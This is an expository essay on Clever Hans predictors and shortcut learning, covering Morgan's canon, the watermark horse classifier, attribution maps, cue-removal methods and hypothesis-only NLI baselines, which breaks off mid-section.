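# Clever Hans predictors and shortcut learning: when the lower explanation is also the shorter one

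## Low explanations and short explanations

A Clever Hans predictor is a machine-learning model that gets right answers by relying on something that happens to accompany them. The standard example is an image classifier that recognized some photographs of horses by a watermark in the corner. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) cut the watermark out of such a photograph, and the classifier no longer recognized the horse. When they pasted the watermark into a picture of a car, the classifier labeled the car a horse.

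The term "Clever Hans predictor" comes from a horse, Hans, who seemed to understand human language and do arithmetic. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the research on such models, careful examination showed that Hans had learned to rely on slight changes in his questioners' faces and could not answer when he could not see them.

Both cases invite a deflationary explanation, one that credits a system with less than its performance suggests. For the classifier, that explanation is "it reads the watermark," and its rival is "it recognizes horses." The watermark explanation is attractive for two reasons that readers easily confuse. First, it is lower, meaning that it posits a less sophisticated capacity, because detecting a fixed mark is simpler than telling a horse from a cow in any posture and light. Second, it may also be shorter.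 This is so if a few words about the watermark are enough to work out the classifier's verdicts, including its mistakes, while the rival needs a long list of corrections.

Many deflationary explanations are low without being short. Saying that a chatbot "only repeats patterns from its training text" posits a less sophisticated capacity than saying that it understands the question. But that explanation isn't enough to predict the chatbot's answer to a given question, and a description of the patterns that was detailed enough would be enormous. So it helps to ask separately how sophisticated a capacity an explanation posits and how long the explanation must be to predict the behavior.

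### Morgan's canon and the meanings of "simple"

This distinction arose in the study of animal behavior long before machine learning. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan wrote that an action should not be attributed to a higher psychical faculty if one that "stands lower in the psychological scale" can account for it. Psychologists now call this rule Morgan's canon. A later edition restates it in terms of processes that stand lower in "psychological evolution and development". Both versions concern the evolutionary level of the process, not the length of the explanation. The later edition adds that the canon does not exclude the higher interpretation where there is already independent evidence that the animal has the higher process.

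Morgan expected critics to object that the higher explanation could be shorter. They might say it is simpler to suppose that an animal reasoned its way to a clever action than to explain the action by many small results of practical experience. Morgan granted that it often is, but replied that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". He pointed out that a sudden rift in the earth's crust would be a simpler origin for the canyon of the Colorado than a stream wearing away rock for ages, and that direct creation would be a simpler origin for living things than evolution. Scientists accept the more roundabout account in both cases. In the cases Morgan was considering, then, his canon favored the lower explanation even though the higher one was simpler.

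He had a further answer, which bears directly on machines. The intellectual explanation is simple, he wrote, only on the assumption of "a correlative complexity in the mental nature of the animal". The explanation "it reasoned" is short because it assumes a mind that can reason, and such a mind is complicated. The length of an explanation reflects the complexity of the statement, which is different from the complexity of the mechanism it describes. A short sentence can describe the behavior of very elaborate machinery, and a crude mechanism can behave in a way that takes pages to write down.

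Later psychologists mostly lost the distinction. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, traces the misreading from 1899 onward. He thinks E. G. Boring's widely used *History of Experimental Psychology* (1929) misled many animal psychologists by presenting the canon as the law of parsimony applied to animals. Thomas holds that parsimony may have been nearly the opposite of what Morgan intended. He also quotes a critic, Adams, who observed in 1928 that the canon "may on occasion work to exactly opposite effect" from parsimony.

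One of Thomas's own examples shows that counting the parts of an explanation may settle little. In an oddity task, an animal has to choose the object that differs from the others. An animal that does well may have acquired the concept of the odd one out, or it may only have learned to use the first trial of each new problem to choose correctly on the trials that follow, which psychologists call a learning set. One could prefer the learning set explanation because it requires three components of memory and the concept requires four. Thomas finds it more efficient to look at the trials. The concept explanation requires better-than-chance choices on the first trial of a problem, whereas a learning set shows only from the second trial on. Because this difference is observable, there is no need to decide how much weight to give a component of memory.

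According to Halina (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Morgan’s Canon*, the parsimony reading is still dominant, but its adherents disagree about what simplicity is. Some count cognitive processes and favor the hypothesis with the fewest. Others count evolutionary changes and favor the hypothesis that requires the fewest. A third group ranks capacities in a hierarchy, with associative learning at the bottom and abilities such as imagination or attributing thoughts to others near the top. These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same animal. Because chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, the hypothesis with the fewest evolutionary changes may be that they have a humanlike grasp of causes in addition to associative learning, but that hypothesis includes more cognitive processes than the alternative. Philosophers also disagree about whether to follow the canon at all, and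 Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, side with Morgan against most of them.

Of these measures, the hierarchy is closest to lowness. The evolutionary ladder doesn't apply to machines, so one has to compare the capacities themselves by what the system must be able to tell apart and across how much variation. This is easy when comparing the recognition of a watermark with that of a horse, but harder in other cases. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that rely on texture and largely ignore shape, so they label a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Recognizing texture is probably the lower capacity, since it requires only local patches of the picture, but the gap is much narrower than the one between recognizing a horse and recognizing a watermark.

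### Cues, shortcuts and Clever Hans predictors

A cue is a feature of the input that accompanies the right answer in the data but is not what the task is about. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on a cue, so it succeeds on the usual test data but fails when the cue no longer accompanies the right answer. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that succeeds on some set of inputs because it uses a shortcut.

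Researchers commonly get the usual test data by splitting one collection of examples at random, then train the model on one part and test it on the other. A cue that accompanies the right answer in the training part will also accompany it in the test part, so a model that relies on the cue will pass.

In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers put the objects in other positions, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller.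 Each rule takes one line to state, so a preference for short explanations could not have told them apart, and neither could any amount of testing on pictures of that kind.

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. Only some possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also fit test data of the same kind. Shortcuts do both but fail on data that differ systematically, where only the intended solution still works. They concede that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

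Other researchers use different names for the same failure, including spurious correlation, simplicity bias and dataset bias. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities that use these names mostly cite their own members. Several surveys and theoretical papers have tried to give a single formal definition, but their definitions differ in ways that affect what one can conclude from calling something a "shortcut".

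Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, start from groups. Every input x has a correct label y and also some attribute a that is not supposed to decide the label, and each pair g = (y, a) defines a group. If the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the attribute is the background, there are four groups: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on land and landbirds on water. A model that goes by the background is right about the two groups where bird and background agree and wrong about the other two. Its average score may still be excellent, because photographers seldom catch a landbird in front of water. For this reason the measure of interest is the error on the worst group,

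L(f) = max over g of E[ ℓ(f(x), y) | g ],

where f is the model, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer and E is the average within the group.

Ye and colleagues call the attribute "non-predictive" of the label. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a cue may predict the label perfectly in the data at hand, as when every picture of a waterbird bears a photographer's signature and no picture of a landbird does. It therefore calls a correlation spurious when it links the answer to an input feature irrelevant to the task, however strong the correlation, and says a model uses a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Some spurious correlations hold in the world at large, such as that between waterbirds and water, while others, like the signature, arise only from how someone collected the data. On this account, Clever Hans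 behavior, which researchers have seldom formalized, corresponds to relying on a shortcut.

Which features are relevant depends on the task someone has set. If the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the misleading one, even though the model had not changed. Calling a rule a shortcut therefore partly means comparing it with a purpose. But whether the model relies on the background is a question about its behavior, and we can weigh two explanations of that behavior against each other without agreeing on what the model should have learned.

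Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, still find no unified definition. Some authors define a shortcut by its failure when the data change, others by the lack of a causal link to the answer, and others by its sensitivity to small hostile alterations of the input. Their own definition works with pairs of inputs on which two features disagree. Take handwritten digits printed in red or green, where the task is to say whether the digit is below five. Collect the pairs that differ in color but belong to the same digit class, and call this set A; collect the pairs that share a color but belong to different digit classes, and call it B. For each set, compute

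S = the average of [1 if the model gives both inputs the same answer, otherwise 0] − [1 if both have the same correct answer, otherwise 0].

A model that uses only color gives different answers to the two members of every pair in A, though the correct answers are the same, so S(A) = 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer to both members of every pair in B, though the correct answers differ, so S(B) = 1 − 0 = 1. Its shortcut bias is (S(B) − S(A))/2 = 1, the maximum. A model that uses only the digit scores 0 on both sets and has a bias of 0.

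The definition is precise but very permissive. Li and colleagues prove that whenever a model's accuracy is strictly between zero and one, some shortcut feature exists relative to the correct one. In a two-way task, they count any property with exactly two values as a feature, so the output of a model that gives both answers is itself a feature. If that output replaces color, an imperfect model again has a bias of 1. But saying that the model goes by whatever makes it answer as it does explains nothing, and describing that feature might require listing the model's answers one at a time. Showing that a model has a shortcut in this formal sense therefore doesn't show that anyone can name a cue in a few words.

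Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, describe the effect more loosely as being "right for the wrong reasons" and apply the phrase to models that learn without labels. One model they examined represents X-ray images by their similarity, and it treated pairs of COVID-positive scans as similar because of writing that appeared on both. A classifier built on that model was right about every image from one source but wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-negative cases from another. The words "on some set of inputs" in the definition of a Clever Hans predictor allow for this unevenness, since a model may succeed by a shortcut on some images and by something better on others.

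### The rule and its exceptions

An explanation's length is roughly the length of its rule plus the length of a list of corrections, one for each input where the rule mispredicts the model's answer. The rule and corrections together reproduce the model's behavior completely, so explanations can be compared by their total length. An input that the model gets wrong needs no correction if the rule predicts that wrong answer.

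Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 pictures, 500 of which show horses. It answers "horse" to 450 of the horse pictures and to no others. Of those 450 pictures, 440 have a watermark, and no other picture does. The rule "it answers 'horse' when there is a watermark" needs 10 exceptions, while "it answers 'horse' when there is a horse" needs 50. The watermark rule is the lower explanation, and it is also shorter because it needs fewer exceptions.

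If the verdicts stay the same but only 100 of the 450 pictures carry the watermark, the watermark rule needs 350 exceptions, while the horse rule still needs 50. A proportion of about that size is realistic, since Lapuschkin and colleagues report the mark on about one fifth of the horse pictures in their data. The classifier may well rely on the watermark wherever it appears, and cutting it out may well change the answer, but "it reads the watermark" is now the longer explanation of what the classifier does with the 1,000 pictures. That explanation becomes short again if it is meant to cover only the 100 marked pictures. An explanation's domain is the set of inputs on which it is meant to account for the behavior, and comparing the lengths of two rival explanations is meaningful only if they have the same domain.

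The count also leaves out what the reader already knows. "Horse" is a short word for a reader who knows what horses look like, but an explanation that had to convey this from nothing would be very long. Morgan's remark about correlative complexity applies here, since a statement that uses a familiar concept looks simple only because the reader supplies the complex part. "Watermark" also relies on the reader's knowledge, though less heavily. A fair comparison includes the length of describing the concepts in both explanations or in neither, and calculated code lengths make explicit how much of that length is included.

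Machine-learning researchers use "simple" in another sense, for features that a network learns easily in training. Delzer and Bender use the term "simplicity bias" for networks' tendency to prefer such features when several would work. A feature that a network learns easily may still be hard for a person to describe. For example, Geirhos and colleagues mention cues made of high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye. Explaining a network's behavior by a rule based on these cues would attribute no great capacity to the network, but a plain description of the rule could be long.

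### Four combinations

Since lowness and length vary separately, an explanation can combine them in four ways. Both terms are comparative, so each example needs a rival.

| Explanation | Rival | Capacity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier answers "horse" when there is a watermark (where nearly all its "horse" verdicts fall on marked pictures) | It recognizes horses | Lower | Short |
| The program finds each sum in a stored table of answers | It adds the numbers | Lower | Long |
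| The calculator adds the numbers | It finds each sum in a stored table of answers | Higher | Short |
| The dog opens the gate because of a whole set of beliefs, wishes and plans | It repeats a movement that once opened the gate | Higher | Long |

Explaining a calculator's answers by a lookup table assumes little more than the ability to find an entry in a list. But "it has a table" doesn't give us any of the answers until we write the table out, and for sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 the table has 10,000 entries. Shortening this to "a table of correct sums" would give us every answer, but only because the phrase relies on the rule of addition. "It adds the numbers" covers all 10,000 cases in four words, along with any larger sums that fit on the display. Preferring the table merely because it is the lower explanation therefore means choosing a much longer one.

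Halina relates that Morgan's own dog lifted the latch of a gate with its head by accident, and from that accident came to learn how to open the gate. Someone could instead credit the dog with a wish to get out, a belief about what latches do and a plan for raising this one, but would then need a further motive for every time it pushed its head in the wrong place. That explanation is both higher and longer, so we can reject it without choosing between the two measures.

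In the middle rows, the lower explanation is the longer one, so we have to choose between the lower explanation and the shorter one. In the top row, the same explanation is both lower and shorter, which is why Clever Hans predictors seem to support the deflationary side so easily. But the invented classifier no longer belonged in that row once its watermark became rare, even though all its verdicts stayed the same. What evidence shows that a real case belongs there?

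## Finding a suspected cue and editing it: the watermark classifier

Researchers have to suspect a cue before they can test whether a model relies on it, and test scores help little with that. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to measure progress in recognizing twenty kinds of object. The horse classifier with the watermark was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarizes small patches of a picture statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The other model was a neural network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL pictures.

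The measure was average precision. A model ranks all the test pictures by how strongly it scores them as "horse," and it gets 100 if every picture with a horse ranks above every picture without one. The Fisher vector model scored 80.45 on horses and the neural network 81.60, a difference that was not statistically significant. Over all twenty classes, the Fisher vector model was much weaker, with an average of 59.99 against 72.12, and on birds it scored 45.90 against 80.77. But it also did about as well as the neural network on chairs and sofas, so the near tie on horses, though odd in hindsight, was no reason to look for a watermark.

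### How relevance propagation shares out a score

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the watermark with attribution maps, which show how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. They made the maps by layer-wise relevance propagation, which takes the model's score for an answer, such as "horse," and distributes it back through the model one layer at a time to the pixels.

Each neuron passes its share, called its relevance, to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If z_ij is the contribution of neuron i to the activation of neuron j in the next layer, and R_j is the relevance of neuron j, then

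R_i = sum over j of [ z_ij / (sum over all i′ of z_i′j) ] × R_j.

Suppose a tiny network gives "horse" a score of 10, with 6 coming from hidden neuron A and 4 from hidden neuron B. Neuron A got three quarters of its input from pixel 1 and one quarter from pixel 2, so these pixels receive 4.5 and 1.5 of its 6. Neuron B got half its input from pixel 2 and half from pixel 3, so each receives 2. The pixels end up with 4.5, 3.5 and 2, which add up to the original 10. The fractions at each neuron always sum to one, so the relevance passed back to the pixels always adds up to the score. A pixel's share can be negative if it counts against the answer.

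This differs from the older method of sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the two on a network that played the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Relevance fell on the ball itself, while sensitivity was highest around it, where moving the ball would have changed the predicted score most. The network had also learned to dig a tunnel through the wall, and the tunnel appeared in the relevance maps but not in the sensitivity maps.

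However, several rules for dividing relevance produce maps that add up to the score, exactly or nearly, so a map that does so isn't uniquely correct. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules for the two image classifiers. For the Fisher vector model, they spread each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, which made that model's maps coarser than the network's. A map is therefore better evidence of where to look than of exactly how much a feature matters.

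### The watermark and its edits

For certain horse pictures, the neural network's relevance map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted a small copyright notice in the lower left corner. The researchers then found similar notices along the bottom of about 20% of the collection's horse pictures, in both the training and test sets. The marked pictures came from a single online archive of horse photographs. Nobody had reported the marks in almost a decade, perhaps because people checking a "horse" label focus on the horse.

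The map only suggested that the Fisher vector model relied on the watermark, so the researchers tested this with two edits. When they cut the watermark out of a horse picture, the model no longer detected the horse. The strong relevance in the corner of its map vanished, while the rest of the map stayed the same. The neural network received the same edited picture, and neither its answer nor its map changed. The researchers then added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher vector model had correctly classified as containing no horse, and the model now detected one. Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who investigated the horse Hans, had used the same pair of tests when he withheld the questioner's signals and then produced them deliberately.

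Removing the watermark from the horse picture showed that the model needed it there, since the horse alone was not enough. Adding it to the car picture showed that the watermark could make the model answer "horse" when there was no horse, at least on a meadow, where horses are common. The neural network served as a control, because its score should have dropped too if cutting out the mark had made the horse hard to recognize.

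These edits tested individual pictures, but Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared how many horses each model found in pictures with and without the watermark across the whole test set. The Fisher vector model found a considerably larger share of the horses in marked pictures, while the watermark made little difference to the neural network's results. This comparison is weaker evidence than an edit because marked and unmarked pictures may differ in other ways, but it shows that the edited examples were not isolated cases.

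### Four strategies for recognizing a horse

Short accounts of the case usually don't mention that four fifths of the horse pictures had no copyright tag. Delzer and Bender, for instance, list it among the popular examples as "predicting horse because of a copyright tag in the corner". That describes what the model did with the tagged pictures, but the model had to rely on something else in the rest.

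To find out what, Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the maps by machine, with a method they call spectral relevance analysis. It looks for groups of similar attribution maps, on the assumption that a model which uses the same cue in many pictures will produce similar maps for them. First, the researchers computed a map for every horse picture and shrank all the maps to the same size, 20 by 20 cells. Then they linked each map to the few others it most resembled. The links form a table W, in which w_ij is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 if they are not. From it they computed the matrix

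L = D − W,

where D lists along its diagonal how many links each map has.

The eigenvalues of L show how many separate groups there are. Take a group of maps with links among themselves and none to the outside, and write down a vector with 1 for each member and 0 for every other map. For a member, multiplying by L gives its number of links minus its number of links within the group, which is zero. For a non-member it gives zero as well. So every isolated group adds one eigenvalue of exactly zero. Real groups have a few stray links between them, so the analyst looks for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a sudden jump. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a rescaled version of L so that they could compare classes of different sizes.)

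The horse maps of the Fisher vector model fell into four groups:

- maps that highlighted a horse, usually with its rider
- maps that highlighted the watermark in upright pictures
- maps that highlighted the watermark in wide pictures
- maps that highlighted wooden hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping

The watermark accounts for two groups because the method compares where relevance falls, and the mark ends up in different places when upright and wide pictures are made the same shape. The computer sorted the maps, but people had to look at the groups to say what each had in common. The neural network's maps for the same pictures formed a single group. The photographs themselves also formed a single group, so sorting them without the maps would not have revealed the watermark.

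Many of the unmarked horse pictures came from riding tournaments, so hurdles were a useful cue. Both models found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector model's maps highlighted the hurdle. The neural network's maps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees instead. A horse photographed from the front as it jumps is a tall, narrow shape, and such pictures were easy for the network to classify. Comparing scores with and without a suspected cue is therefore not enough to show that a model relies on it. The evidence that the Fisher vector model used hurdles rests on the maps, and is weaker than the evidence for the watermark, which the researchers removed and added to test its effect.

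"It reads the watermark" is a good explanation of one part of how the classifier handled horses. Working out how much of its score the watermark could account for takes a separate calculation, but the four groups already show that the watermark can't account for all of it. The same model's handling of boats is closer to what people usually think the horse case shows. For almost all the boat pictures, it relied on water in the lower part of the picture. Boats below the horizon, and a person who blocked the water, counted against "boat." The model classified a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane," while the neural network still treated the wreck's outline as evidence of a boat.

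Lapuschkin and colleagues give two reasons why the models differed. The Fisher vector model summarizes fixed regions of the picture separately, so it can easily learn to associate something in a particular region with a particular label. The PASCAL collection is also small and not very varied, whereas the neural network had already learned from ImageNet, whose categories include zebras and sorrel horses.

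### The neural network's own cue

The neural network also relied on cues. When Lapuschkin and colleagues ran the same analysis on all twenty classes, the network's relevance maps for aeroplanes split into unusually distinct groups. In one small group, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture, where there was no aeroplane.

The edges came from how the researchers had prepared the pictures. The network accepts only square inputs, so they had shrunk each photograph until its longer side measured 256 pixels and filled the empty strips by repeating the pixels at the photograph's border. For an aeroplane against a clear sky, this produces a smooth blue band, which the network had learned to use as evidence of an aeroplane. The researchers had found the watermark by eye, but they had already looked through maps for all twenty classes by hand and missed the padding. The padding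 therefore shows better than the watermark what the automatic sorting can add.

To test the suspicion, they made the pictures square in five other ways: mirroring the photograph's edge, cropping it, or filling the bands with sky blue, a random uniform color or random noise. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score of the aeroplane pictures, noise the most and sky blue the least. In pictures without aeroplanes, bands of a suitable uniform color raised the score. The effect was larger in about 3,800 wide pictures, which have bands at the top and bottom, than in about 900 upright ones, which have them at the sides. This fits the way people photograph aircraft, with the camera tilted up and only sky above and below the plane.

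Yet Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network did not depend mainly on the padding to recognize aeroplanes, since most of the relevance fell on the aircraft. The edits prove that the padding had an effect, but an edit can show that a cue contributes to a score without showing that the cue decides the answer. "It reads the padding" would be wrong as a general account of the network's answers on aeroplanes, although it is a lower explanation than "it recognizes aeroplanes."

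### The tank story

An older, often repeated story about a cue has no such record. In the story, researchers train a neural network to detect tanks in photographs, and it succeeds. Then they realize that they took the pictures with tanks under different conditions from the pictures without tanks, and that the network has learned something useless, such as the time of day. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of the story's origins, concludes that this probably never happened.

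The versions disagree on basic facts. Fraser (1998) sets the story in the 1980s, when the Pentagon supposedly wanted computers to watch for enemy tanks, and describes 100 photographs of tanks behind trees and 100 of trees alone. *Detecting Tanks*, a post that collects early tellings, quotes one from 1992 that places the events in the early days of the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, and already calls them a "legend". Some readers had proposed a set of army images collected at Fort Carson in November 1993 as the source, but the 1992 version is older than those images. The cue also differs between versions. It may be the time of day, the weather or the way someone developed the film.

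The failure in the story is quite possible, and similar failures have been documented. But without the photographs or the network, nobody can check whether the lighting explained all of the network's answers or only a fifth of them. The story is a better warning than the horse classifier, which had four strategies, because in the story the lighting explains everything.

### What attribution maps miss

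Finding the watermark by eye took some luck. The mark was small, visible and always near the bottom of the picture, and one horse picture in five had it, so anyone who browsed enough maps would come across it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined less favorable conditions in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight background blur to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs, so that they knew which cue each model relied on.

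To confirm that a model had learned a cue, they took pictures that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class. They then added the cue, as in the sports-car edit, and measured the percentage of pictures that switched to that class. They classed a model as relying on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three cues.

They then compared attribution maps from the two kinds of model, using four gradient-based methods that did not include relevance propagation. When the analyst knew about the tag and looked at pictures that contained it, the maps highlighted it for models that relied on it, but also for sound models. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. For the dog photographs, the simplest gradient method gave an average similarity of 0.71 for models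 that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that did not. A bright spot on a tag may therefore mean only that the tag is conspicuous. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone who knew it was there.

An analyst who doesn't suspect a cue may also have only pictures without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps can't expose the tag or the stripes in that situation. Their results are slightly more favorable to the maps than this conclusion suggests. For three of the four methods, maps from models trained on tagged pictures resembled maps from sound models only weakly, by the paper's rule of thumb, so the training had left some trace. But a practitioner has no sound model to compare with, and a map of an untagged picture can't highlight a tag.

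People did no better than the similarity scores. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to recommend a dog classifier. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 among participants who saw only the classifier's predictions. It was 3 among those who also saw attribution maps, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible cues. Only one group clearly rejected the faulty classifiers, with a median of 2. This group had been warned and used a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names in advance. The method is of little use to someone who cannot name the cue.

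*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes such a general verdict. It proposes a common score for how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown cues, and argues that some may be effective. That is compatible with the watermark case, where maps revealed a cue nobody had suspected, but it gives no reason to conclude from unremarkable maps that a model doesn't rely on such cues.

In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out that attribution maps can miss a model's sensitivity to size, position or color, and that they cannot highlight the absence of a feature. One of their data sets contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, which the model has to classify as primordial or growing. The correct criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are usually also larger.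 A map that highlights the follicle looks right whether the model relies on the layers or the size, because both belong to the same part of the image.

### Edits that change more than the cue

An edit is stronger evidence than a map if it changes nothing the model responds to except the cue. The padding experiment shows how hard this can be. Random noise removed the smooth band but added sharp texture not found in any sky, and that texture may itself have lowered the aeroplane score. Cropping also removed the band, but it enlarged the middle of the picture. Neither result would be convincing alone, but the conclusion is credible because edits with different side effects all lowered the score, and the closest substitute for the original band lowered it least.

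The watermark edits leave less doubt. Cutting out the mark might leave a visible patch, and the Fisher vector model could have responded to the patch rather than to the loss of the mark. The neural network's answer stayed the same, but that doesn't rule this out, because the two models work differently. But a patch can't explain why adding the mark to a car picture made the Fisher vector model label it a horse. Cutting an equally large area from elsewhere in the horse picture would have been a further check.

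A neural network's answer can also flip after a tiny change that looks like faint noise and matches no feature a person would recognize. Delzer and Bender warn that such a change is no evidence of which concepts the network relies on. Programs that search for an edit that changes the answer therefore have to keep the picture realistic, so that it resembles something that could have appeared in the model's data.

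### Removing a cue from the model

Researchers can also try to change the model, rather than the picture, so that it stops using the cue. Delzer and Bender tested five ways to do this on small, heavily skewed data sets. One of the data sets was a deliberate copy of the watermark problem. The task was to tell smiling from unsmiling faces, and every picture had a watermark in the corner. In one version, the mark was bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. In a second version, 98% of the smiling faces had a faint mark, while half of the unsmiling faces had a bold mark and half a faint one. The training set contained 800 pictures, with only eight from each rare combination.

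The uncorrected network was right 94% of the time on validation pictures with the same skew as the first version, but only 51.3% of the time on test pictures with equal numbers of all four combinations. A model that used only the watermark would have scored 50% on the test pictures. In this case one cue explains nearly all of the network's behavior, but the researchers had put that cue in every picture and almost always matched it to the answer.

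Four of the methods need someone to label which pictures have the cue. Deep feature reweighting uses the labels to retrain the network's last layer on equal numbers of each combination of class and cue. Group DRO continues training the network with extra weight on the combinations it gets most wrong. The other two methods first look for a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC then removes the representation's variation along that direction, while RR-ClArC trains the network further with a penalty for responding to that direction.

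Bender and colleagues' method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't need these labels. A program alters each picture just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the face has actually gone from unsmiling to smiling. If only the watermark has become bolder, the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label, and the network learns not to treat a bold watermark as a sign of a smile. The edit comes first and reveals the cue, which reverses the order used in the horse case.

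The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the test pictures, both as an average over the four combinations of smile and watermark and for the worst combination. The labels for the cue were accurate.

| Method | First version: average | First version: worst | Lopsided version: average | Lopsided version: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 7.3 | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 57.5 | 34.1 | 58.2 | 1.5 |
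| Group DRO | 56.3 | 4.8 | 64.0 | 42.7 |
| P-ClArC | 65.9 | 27.6 | 65.6 | 14.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7 | 32.6 | 80.5 | 65.4 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 79.6 | 51.2 | 86.6 | 84.4 |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation also had the best average in six of the nine data sets. These results call for caution, partly because Delzer and Bender both co-wrote the 2025 paper that promotes the method. In their experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the skew, as a stand-in for a human expert, and the other methods had no such helper. On one version of a set of tissue images, where the cue was the color cast of a particular hospital's slides, the method left the average at 75.4% and lowered the worst result from 42.1% to 36.2%. The validation sets contained as few as two pictures of a rare combination, so which version of a corrected network the researchers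 kept was partly a matter of luck.

The comparison also tested spectral relevance analysis under harder conditions than the horse pictures. Delzer and Bender used it to produce the cue labels that four of the methods need, but they could not get usable labels for four of the nine data sets. These included both versions of a task where the network had to recognize blond hair and the cue was the person's sex, which shows in many facial features at once. Some of the successes took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the cue could have repeated them. Poor labels can also do harm. On the follicle images, RR-ClArC raised the average from 72.5% to 79.8% with accurate labels but lowered it to 68.8% with labels from the clustering.

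All of these experiments corrected a classifier with one task. Kauffmann and colleagues, who adapted relevance propagation to models trained without labels, argue that a cue in such a model can do wider damage. Developers build many classifiers on the same model, so a cue in its representation can affect all of them. Correcting one classifier leaves the cue in place for the rest.

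## Withholding the information the task requires

Cutting out a watermark tests for a cue that researchers already suspect. They can also look for cues without suspecting a specific one, by withholding the information the task requires and checking whether a model still succeeds. A model trained and tested this way is called a partial-input baseline.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to build a partial-input baseline. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep and reduce every training and test example to that part. Then they train a model from scratch on the reduced training examples and test it on the reduced test set. A model that learned nothing could still score the majority-class rate, the score for always giving the most common answer. If the baseline does clearly better than that, the part of the input it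 received contains information about the answer.

### Inference without the premise

The best-known baselines of this kind come from natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. The answer is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it must be false, and "neutral" if it might be either. SNLI contains about 570,000 of these pairs, with photo captions as the premises. Crowd workers read each caption and wrote one hypothesis for each answer. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was "There are at least three people on a loading dock", and the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks".

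In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the captions needed to judge them. Using only single words and pairs of neighboring words, it gave the right answer for 67.0% of the SNLI test set, against a majority-class rate of 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a later collection with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources, the classifier scored 53.9% on familiar kinds of text and 52.3% on unfamiliar kinds, against majority-class rates of about 35%.

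In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) got 69.0% accuracy on SNLI with a neural network given only the hypothesis. This method beat the majority-class rate on six of the ten datasets they tried. The gain was largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the dataset.

Some words nearly gave the answer away. For each word w and answer l, Poliak and colleagues computed

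p(l | w) = (number of times w occurs with answer l) / (number of times w occurs).

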